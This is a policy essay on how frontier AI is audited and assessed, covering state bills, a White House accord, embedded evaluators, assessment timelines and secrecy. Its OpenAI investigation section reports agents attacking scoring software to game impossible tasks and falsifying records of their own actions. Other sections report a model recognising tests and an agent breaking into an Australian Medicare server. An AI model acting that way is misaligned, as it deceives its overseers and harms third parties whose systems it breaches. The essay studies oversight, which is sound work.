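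At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, arguing that there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work and that a registry without them would create distrust (Citizen Portal). The Chamber has a point. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI auditors have barely started to agree on standards, which financial auditors have had decades to do. Still, auditors are unlikely to develop such standards before anyone hires them.

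### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
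2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and set standards together. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

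| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The legislature in outline, the developer in detail | The state | The companies |
| Who approves the auditor? | The developer, within the Act's rules | A state agency | The company |
| Who pays? | The developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the company |
| What may the auditor inspect? | Compliance and internal controls | Whatever the developer agrees to submit | Controls, monitoring and detection |
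| Who receives the report? | The developer, then the public in summary | Presumably the developer | A committee of the company's board |
| What follows a bad report? | The Attorney General can enforce the Act | Nothing automatic | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

The board committee is the Accord's most useful element because it lets the auditor complain to someone above the managers who run the controls. But directors act for the company, and the Accord does not require them to make those complaints public.

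### Evaluators with a desk at the company

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

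Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
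- METR is in the third, which combines employee-like access with similar publishing rights.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, but it chooses its own evaluators. OpenAI would also choose its own, though it does not appear to have announced a comparable arrangement yet. CNA reports that both companies sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open during its talks.

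Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, doubts that six people are enough. He notes in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he predicts that METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but a smaller METR team had already found something important at Anthropic, in a project that co-founder Sam McCandlish calls separate from the embedded evaluators (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

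That project examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

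METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

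The difference between "below two" and "about two" matters because a reader of the public version would have come away with more confidence than Anthropic had. It also affects Anthropic's own safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have raised that doubt on the same evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check it either.

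### The investigation at OpenAI

METR's best-documented investigation concerns the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings and the terms on which the investigators worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) credits both organisations with the analysis, but the three researchers carried out a single investigation, so METR's and Redwood's copies of the report do not corroborate each other.

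The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. For that visit, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They would have learned little from this set about agents that used the shared message board but took no part in the attack. They pointed out the limits of the data in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for any agent that had used the board. They spent six days at the offices in all.

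Shortly before the first visit, METR had published a list of the access that a thorough investigation needs, which The Decoder summarises. The investigators at OpenAI had about half of it:

| What a thorough investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
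| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave training out |

They established that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that software worked, rather than to steal the answers. Without knowing this, a developer might conclude that it only needed to hide the answers better. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions.

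OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The agreed scope left out several questions that a regulator would probably ask first, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. It also left out a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the redactions they mark in the text.

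They also depended on OpenAI's technology. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, with about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught the model making several errors and admit that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They were right to use the model, but a second investigation with another company's model would have been a valuable check.

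The public would have heard about the attack anyway, because OpenAI wrote its own report. But OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work, so it is hard to tell how much its report would have contained without them. Their clearest contribution was assessing the strength of the evidence. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. They also listed the questions they had not examined, which a company reporting on itself has little reason to do.

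### Public assessment or private assurance

A company can use an outside check to reassure its directors, customers and investors. This private assurance can make a product safer, but it does not give citizens a say. The Accord offers little beyond private assurance, because the companies set the standards and the auditors report to the companies' boards.

Illinois comes closer to public assessment because its legislature made the audit compulsory and the Attorney General can act on a violation. But the developer writes the framework it is audited against and chooses the auditor, and the public sees only a summary. If the auditor finds that the company complied with its framework, legislators still have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

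METR's reports are more informative than an Illinois summary is likely to be, and they can embarrass the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings on acceleration. McCandlish replied the same day, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. But nobody could have made him reply, and Anthropic can decline to invite METR again. The reports also concern one company's conduct, so someone else has to work out what faster AI research means for everyone outside it and what governments could do about it.

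### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to keep the client. Under the Illinois law, a developer hires an auditor every year, so a developer that dislikes a finding could look for a more accommodating auditor the next year. Even an honest auditor could favor the client by giving it the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence is unclear, as evidence about AI often is.

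The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is a well-known warning from financial auditing. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved its accounts until shortly before the collapse. Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. One scandal cannot prove that the fees caused the audit failure, but there is also experimental evidence.

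Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced the new rules together, and later added a bonus for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

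METR avoids the conflict of interest that fees create by relying on donations and taking no payment from the companies it assesses, apart from free use of their models. But it still depends on those companies to invite it in. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls on drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and METR's later criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is willing to publish unwelcome results, but its dependence on invitations is still a conflict of interest.

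A state could copy the Gujarat system. It would keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer at random, and pay them from a levy on all large developers, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. California's registry could supply the list. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do the work, and random assignment among three or four would change little. The state would also have to give auditors a legal right to see records and run models, because a developer has less reason to cooperate with an auditor it did not choose. Government testers could repeat some of the auditors' measurements, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

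A smaller reform would let companies keep choosing their auditors and use the levy to check those auditors. The US Congress did this for financial auditing after Enron's collapse by creating a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and is funded mainly by fees from those companies. A similar board for AI could examine a few audits in depth each year and bar auditors who overlooked obvious problems. Illinois could add such a board without changing the rest of SB 315, whose first audits are not due until 2028.

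## Speed: assessment calendars against release calendars

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), 27 days after it publicly warned that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The average study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took 18 months. At that pace, an assessor who starts when a company announces a model will finish long after people have begun using it, and probably after the company has replaced it.

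### How long each institution takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can keep up with individual models. It published results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on GPT-5.5 on 30 April (according to Digital Today), and on a newer version of Mythos in May. It was quickest when it had to report an accident in its own testing. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* dates the discovery to 28 July, and RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, dates the public account to 4 August. Most other institutions are slower, but they also answer broader questions.

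| Institution | Work | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Average assessment | 18 months | Graves and Schuman |
| Proposed Congressional Office of Technology | Reply to a technical request | 14 days at most | MeriTalk |
| German parliament's office (TAB) | Study of ChatGPT | 10 weeks | Albrecht |
| TAB | Report on AI and biological weapons | About 22 months | EPTA, TAB |
| ECAST, the American deliberation network | NASA forums | About 8 months to an interim report, 15 months in all | Tomblin and colleagues |
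| European Commission | Citizens' panel on virtual worlds | About 2 months from first weekend to last | Petit and Oleart |
| AISI | Tests of GPT-6 Astra | More than 25 days, as testing began before the rollout | AISI, SiliconANGLE |
| AISI | Report on its own incident | 7 days | Engadget, RANE |
| International AI Safety Report | Interim edition | About 6 months | AISI |
| UN panel | Preliminary report | About 3 months | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
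| METR at Anthropic | Study of AI's effect on the pace of research | 11 weeks | Bot Mutiny |
| Auditors under Illinois law | Compliance audit | One a year, from 2028 | Skadden |

These figures leave out the wait before a study starts. A member of the Bundestag who thinks of a question just after one of TAB's selection rounds closes could wait about 18 months for the next round, then almost two years for a study like the one on biological weapons. The research committee can avoid waiting for a round by ordering a study separately, as it seems to have done for the one on ChatGPT.

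### What changes during an 18-month study

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one capabilities index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands about every seven weeks. The average OTA study took eighteen months, or about 78 weeks, so the lead would change hands roughly 11 times during one study. Some of these changes may be small, because a new leader needs only a slightly higher score.

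The length of tasks AI can complete is a better guide to how much the subject of a study would change. If this length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in 18 months. This factor depends heavily on *d*, and estimates of *d* have been falling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months the following February. In June 2026, Anthropic put it at roughly four months for AI tasks more generally.

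| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8-fold |
| 4.7 months | 14-fold |
| 4 months | 23-fold |

At the fastest of these rates, if a model could handle one-hour tasks when a study began, its successor could handle 23-hour tasks by the time the study ended. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements of this kind, could not reliably confirm such a result. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. METR also described its June figures as not robust.

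AISI's estimates have a different weakness. Its February figure assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. AISI has since found that raising the limit changes both what models can do in a test and how fast they appear to improve. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a test with a low limit could greatly understate a model's ability.

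A 23-fold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make it 23 times as harmful. Hospitals, courts and insurers change far more slowly than models do. A study of how they cope with cyberattacks could therefore still be useful after 18 months, while a chapter on what the leading model can do probably would not be.

### GPT-6 Astra from the first warning to the test results

OpenAI's internal safety rules include a "Critical" level of cyber skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be at this level, and confirmed on 1 September that it was.

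During the summer, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, it had also paused some training for two weeks, and it held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

Even so, some outside testers had very little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. Socket reports that the model showed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. More time would not have removed this problem, but it might have allowed Apollo to build tests that were harder to recognise.

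OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the day of the rollout. The change log shows that the company expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests six days later. On 22 September it corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout and 52 days after the first warning, although the system card had already included some of AISI's findings.

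The next table shows what each kind of institution could have contributed by those dates, assuming that the proposed congressional office already existed and that somebody asked it about Astra on 7 August.

| Institution | By the warning, 7 August | By the rollout, 3 September | By AISI's post, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional office with a 14-day limit | Briefings on earlier models | A first reply, due by 21 August | A second reply, covering the system card |
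| Office that takes 18 months | Policy options, if it had started by February 2025 | The same | The same |
| TAB, working as fast as it did on ChatGPT | Policy options from earlier work | Notes from a new study at most | A partial draft, with the study due on 16 October |
| Citizens' panel | Views on acceptable risk, if it had met earlier | One more meeting, if its members were already prepared | Published views on the system card |
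| AISI | Results on earlier models | Findings in OpenAI's system card | Its own public account |
| UN panel | A general report on AI | Little more | A brief on the Hugging Face incident |
| Independent evaluators | Reports on earlier models | METR's account of the Hugging Face incident | A review of Astra, if OpenAI had invited one |

Only a testing institute or an invited evaluator could have supplied new evidence about Astra itself. The other institutions would have needed to start earlier. In February 2025, when nobody outside OpenAI could have commissioned a study of Astra, a committee could still have asked what society should do once a model can break into well-protected networks by itself.

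### Questions that expire and questions that last

In August 2026 there was an urgent need to know whether Astra was safe to release, but by the end of September the question was much less useful. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, and defenders needed to know about that model instead. Findings about one model's abilities are useful for a few months at best, so a parliamentary office that spends 18 months producing them will waste most of its effort.

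The tests also become outdated. AISI had planned to use Zero Energy for several months, according to TRT Haber, but GPT-6.2 Astra got into it on its first attempt, Engadget reports. Testers then have to choose between publishing quickly and checking their work. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, it disclosed that a faulty router setting had given the models an easier start than AISI intended. Publishing on the day of the model's release would have left less time to find such mistakes.

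Other questions outlast any particular model:

- Who bears the loss? If criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers, the cost could fall on the hospital, its patients, the company that sold the faulty software, or the AI developer.
- Which uses are acceptable? Security researchers and criminals may want the same attack code, so somebody has to decide who can get it and what they must prove first.
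- What should trigger a pause? A developer might have to stop training if its model attacks real systems during a test, or only if people suffer harm.

OpenAI answered part of the second question itself. It first limited Astra's most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Socket reports that its subsidised programme for defenders initially gives priority to American organisations, including utilities, local governments, community banks and maintainers of free software. These choices are sensible for an American company, but they also determine who gets help first. A citizens' panel could have considered that question a year earlier without seeing any secret test results.

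Answers to lasting questions still depend on facts that change. A panel might accept that hospitals should bear their own losses while attacks are rare, then change its mind if attacks become common. Assessors can state which facts would change their conclusion, much as TAB did with its "if-then" option for biological weapons. They should also avoid tying a rule to a single test. If a parliament had decided in 2025 to pause releases once a model completed AISI's range The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would have triggered the pause in April 2026, even though that range had no active defenders. Citizens and legislators are better placed to define the harm they want to prevent, and testers can then choose and replace the tests that measure how close that harm is.

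### Faster answers

Short briefings are the easiest remedy. Grunwald says TAB has introduced short formats over the past ten years because politicians wanted information quickly, and the UK's parliamentary office mostly writes briefings. Short formats allow less depth. Albrecht's ten-week study, for example, mostly listed questions for further work. But legislators often have to vote before a full study is ready. Transformer reported in June 2026 that legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year. A short public briefing is better for legislators than having only a company's briefing.

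The 14-day limit in H.R. 10946, the bill to revive OTA, would have required a reply 13 days before the Astra rollout. To reply well in two weeks, the office would need to have already done slower work, for instance on how hospitals handle cyberattacks. If the staff spent all their time on quick replies, they would gradually run out of earlier work to draw on.

The limit also weakens legitimacy. Technical help needs no approval from the cross-party board, so one party could frame the question and quote only the parts of the answer that suit it. MeriTalk does not mention any requirement to publish the answers.

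A faster reply would not make Congress act sooner. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing on the part on the most powerful models. Congress therefore had at least five months to have that part assessed, and a deeper study started on time would have been more useful than a two-week reply. Ministers and security agencies can act within days and have more use for a quick answer.

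### Standing panels and updated reports

A citizens' panel spends much of its time on preparation. Most of the ECAST projects that Kaplan and colleagues list ran into at least a second calendar year. An exception was We, The Internet, which began and ended in 2020. It met online, with 55 people in five places, whereas ECAST's project on driverless vehicles had 317 people in four. It also followed a pilot that started in 2018, so the work took longer than the project's own dates suggest.

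Members of a standing panel could spend several weekends learning about AI in advance, then meet at two or three weeks' notice when a company announced a model like Astra. But the panel would have less legitimacy, because people who have studied AI policy for two years no longer closely resemble their neighbours, and because companies would know whom to lobby. Replacing a third of the members every six months would reduce both problems, though the organisers would have to keep training newcomers.

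Regularly updated reports suit facts that change quickly, but they can go out of date within weeks. When DSIT, AISI's parent ministry, announced the first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, it gave a doubling time of about eight months for some cyber tasks. AISI's February estimate was little more than half that, and by May two new models had significantly outperformed even the faster trend. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

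More frequent updates would be less thorough. The first edition drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems, too much to repeat every month. A monthly update would probably cover test scores and leave out effects on hospitals or jobs, which take longer to study. Outside reviewers would also have less time to find mistakes.

### Assessments triggered by capability thresholds

An assessment could start automatically when a model reaches a set level of capability. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber skill, one level below Critical. If that release had triggered a public assessment, the assessors would have had more than six months before Astra's rollout, ample time for a study as quick as TAB's on ChatGPT and almost enough for a citizens' panel as quick as the NASA forums. Of the remedies, this one does the most to let slow institutions start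 early without guessing which subject will matter.

Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the thresholds and decided when Astra had crossed them. Other testers might have reached a different conclusion. In OpenAI's assessment, experts had Astra work on a hardened browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks. But Socket reports that the security lab Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. The tests differed, so both results may be right. However, a developer that wanted to avoid an assessment could choose the harder tests and report that its model had not crossed the threshold.

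A law could instead let a testing institute declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The institute would need a right to test the model, which AISI and its American counterpart lack. Thresholds also cover only the dangers that someone has defined. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability would not trigger a study of AI's effects on employment or schools.

### Slower releases

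Companies could also wait longer before releasing a model. The voluntary American scheme of June 2026 allows the government up to 30 days with a model, and the proposed American AI Security Act would allow up to 60. Either period is long enough for useful tests but too short to organise a citizens' panel from scratch.

A much longer delay would be hard for a company to sustain alone. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company held a model back for 18 months to allow a full assessment, other developers would probably release something similar well before the 18 months were up. AISI cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability, so the gap could widen again. A delay that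 covered all the leading developers would allow more time for assessment, but governments would have to agree on it and enforce it.

Delay also has drawbacks for the public. Defenders would have to wait for a tool that could help them find flaws in their own systems, while attackers could keep using the models they already had. If a company decides on the delay, the public has no say in who bears these drawbacks. A government would need legal authority to impose a delay and should have to explain its reasons.

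Extra time improves an assessment only if outsiders can use it. OpenAI spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards, which was worth doing, but Apollo still had only three days to test the model.

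## Secrecy: who may see the evidence and who may hear the findings

Most institutions that assess technology could not have tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, however long OpenAI had waited, because they had no way to access it. An assessor of a frontier AI system may need six kinds of evidence. Anyone can collect one of them, the model's public outputs, by using the model. The developer holds the other five: unreleased models, versions without safeguards, training records, incident logs, and details of internal deployment (how the company uses a model in its own work).

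| Evidence | GAO, TAB, citizens' panels, international panels | AISI, CAISI, METR | OTA, if Congress revives it | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | Open to all | Open to all | Open to all | Open to all |
| Unreleased models | If a company volunteers them | By consent | By consent | Unclear |
| Versions without safeguards | If a company volunteers them | By consent | By consent | Probably by law, for models on the EU market |
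| Training records | If published or volunteered | By consent | By subpoena | By law, for models on the EU market |
| Incident logs | If published or volunteered | By consent | By subpoena | By law, for models on the EU market |
| Internal deployment | If published or volunteered | By consent | By subpoena | Unclear |

OTA's board could subpoena a developer's test results but probably not a working copy of the model. Access that depends on developers' consent also favours Britain and the United States over other countries. Singapore signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2026 on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that the agreement does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

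A government can try to get access to models by making it a condition of something companies want. An Australian parliamentary committee proposed that companies wanting to train new models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would work only for companies that want to train there.

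### What assessors can publish

Assessors can often publish results without giving away a developer's commercial secrets. A competitor who reads how often Astra attacked outside software in AISI's tests learns nothing about how OpenAI trained it. Transcripts of an agent's reasoning are harder to publish, because a competitor might learn from them how to train a similar agent. A fair rule would let developers redact methods but not results, and would make them give a reason for each redaction so that readers can tell whether it protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

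The organisations that an AI agent has attacked may want confidentiality too. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, in its review of past incidents, lets them decide whether to be named and publishes a general account if they decline. This is considerate to a small firm that fears losing customers, but a public agency that has been attacked should not have the same choice, because the data it holds belong to other people.

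Hazardous information sometimes stops being hazardous. A description of a flaw in a website is much less dangerous after the owner has fixed the flaw. Security researchers therefore usually tell the owner first and publish later, and OpenAI has suggested similar norms for AI incidents. A trick that defeats the safeguards of many models takes longer to fix, and a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely. In those cases, the assessor can withhold the method but publish how often it worked and what defenders should do.

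Auditors of government computer systems already make this kind of choice. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, weighs accountability to Parliament against cyber risk when it reports on agencies' security, because attackers read public documents too. It has still told Parliament where agencies needed to improve.

National-security secrets are the most difficult to publish, because the government decides what to release and may itself be the subject of the assessment.

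### The missile-defence study of 1988

In a spending act for fiscal year 1986, Congress ordered OTA to study the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Congress wanted classified and unclassified versions of the study, OTA's director recalled in a letter sending the published report to the head of the CIA (Gibbons (1988), in *LETTER TO WILLIAM H. WEBSTER FROM JOHN H. GIBBONS*). Congress also asked specifically whether the necessary software was feasible.

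OTA's work on defence was already controversial. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner 1984), a Heritage Foundation paper, charged that the office might have compromised national security. It also noted that Senator Orrin Hatch (who was on OTA's board by 1988) had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review the office.

According to the preface to *SDI* (1988), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) delivered the classified report to Congress at the end of August 1987, then tried to agree with the Defense Department on what the public could read. The talks made little progress until late November, when the organisation that ran the missile programme intervened. Its staff helped OTA revise the whole report, and by the end of March 1988 both considered the new text unclassified. The Defense Department accepted all of it except the last three chapters. The public version came out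 about nine months after Congress received the classified one.

The chapters withheld from *SDI*, a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), covered ways the Soviet Union might defeat the shield or attack its satellites. OTA maintained that they contained no detail useful to an adversary, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". It printed their tables of contents at the back of the report and put their main conclusions in the summary. In an online archive at Princeton University, the file for each of these chapters is about 6 kilobytes, compared with 282 kilobytes for the chapter on software.

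The software findings therefore reached the public with their supporting analysis. OTA saw a significant probability that the system would fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a real war. It defined "significant" as large enough to take seriously and "catastrophic" as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. Large software systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections, and nobody could test this one under the realistic conditions of a nuclear war. The programme's officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems, including the Minuteman missile, without testing them completely.

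Readers could judge that dispute for themselves, since much of it rested on ordinary engineering experience. But they had to take OTA's word for the summary's finding that Soviet nuclear anti-satellite weapons would pose a significant threat, because the chapters containing the evidence were missing. On 8 June, a short item in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported both conclusions without indicating that the evidence for one of them was secret.

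The review probably harmed the public more than Congress, because Congress had the full report from the start. But members who had read the secret chapters could not quote them in open debate. OTA's subpoena power did not help, because the office already had the evidence and lacked only permission to publish it.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without a password and retrieved both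 public and non-public data.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs how the news spread, using government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, while reviewing old training and test runs |
| 10 September | Nobody yet, though OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
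| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, after staff confirmed the flaw |
| 17 September | Advisers to the minister responsible for the agency |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | The public, from the Prime Minister |

OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government of the breach, and it knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days. The government then took nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute. An assistant to the minister brought up the institute partly because "we will get asked when they were advised".

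A joint committee of the Australian parliament was already studying AI, and it called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses, but a summons is hard to enforce against someone in California, and the committee does not appear to have tried.

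The hearing on 6 October still produced useful admissions. Kwon apologised and explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone. He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That is the most important thing the committee learned, because it means the government's own defences had probably missed the intruder. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. He added that new real-time monitoring had allowed the company to report a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

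The committee could not check much of this. Kwon testified that OpenAI knew of no further breaches of Australian websites, but he was relying on the company's own search of its records. Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case, and MPs had to take his word for that as well. It remains uncertain even whether the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. OpenAI's September email reported no evidence that it had, while Dinheiro Vivo reports that it did read credentials. An independent investigator with OpenAI's transcripts and the server's logs could probably settle the point.

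Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, wrote that the committee should have asked Kwon harder questions. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the committee's deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied any. Both had a point, since MPs cannot be expected to know which logs to ask about, and an expert can help only before the witness leaves.

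Parliament got better evidence about its own government. At Senator Fatima Payman's request, the minister tabled almost 100 pages of messages on 23 November. They show that Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to repair the website, but the agency also had an obvious interest in controlling the news. The messages are more reliable than testimony because officials wrote them before anyone knew parliament would read them.

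The government also commissioned a rapid review by its own agencies. According to Information Age, the government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the rest, and the Prime Minister suggested this was for national security reasons. In answer to an MP's question, the federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

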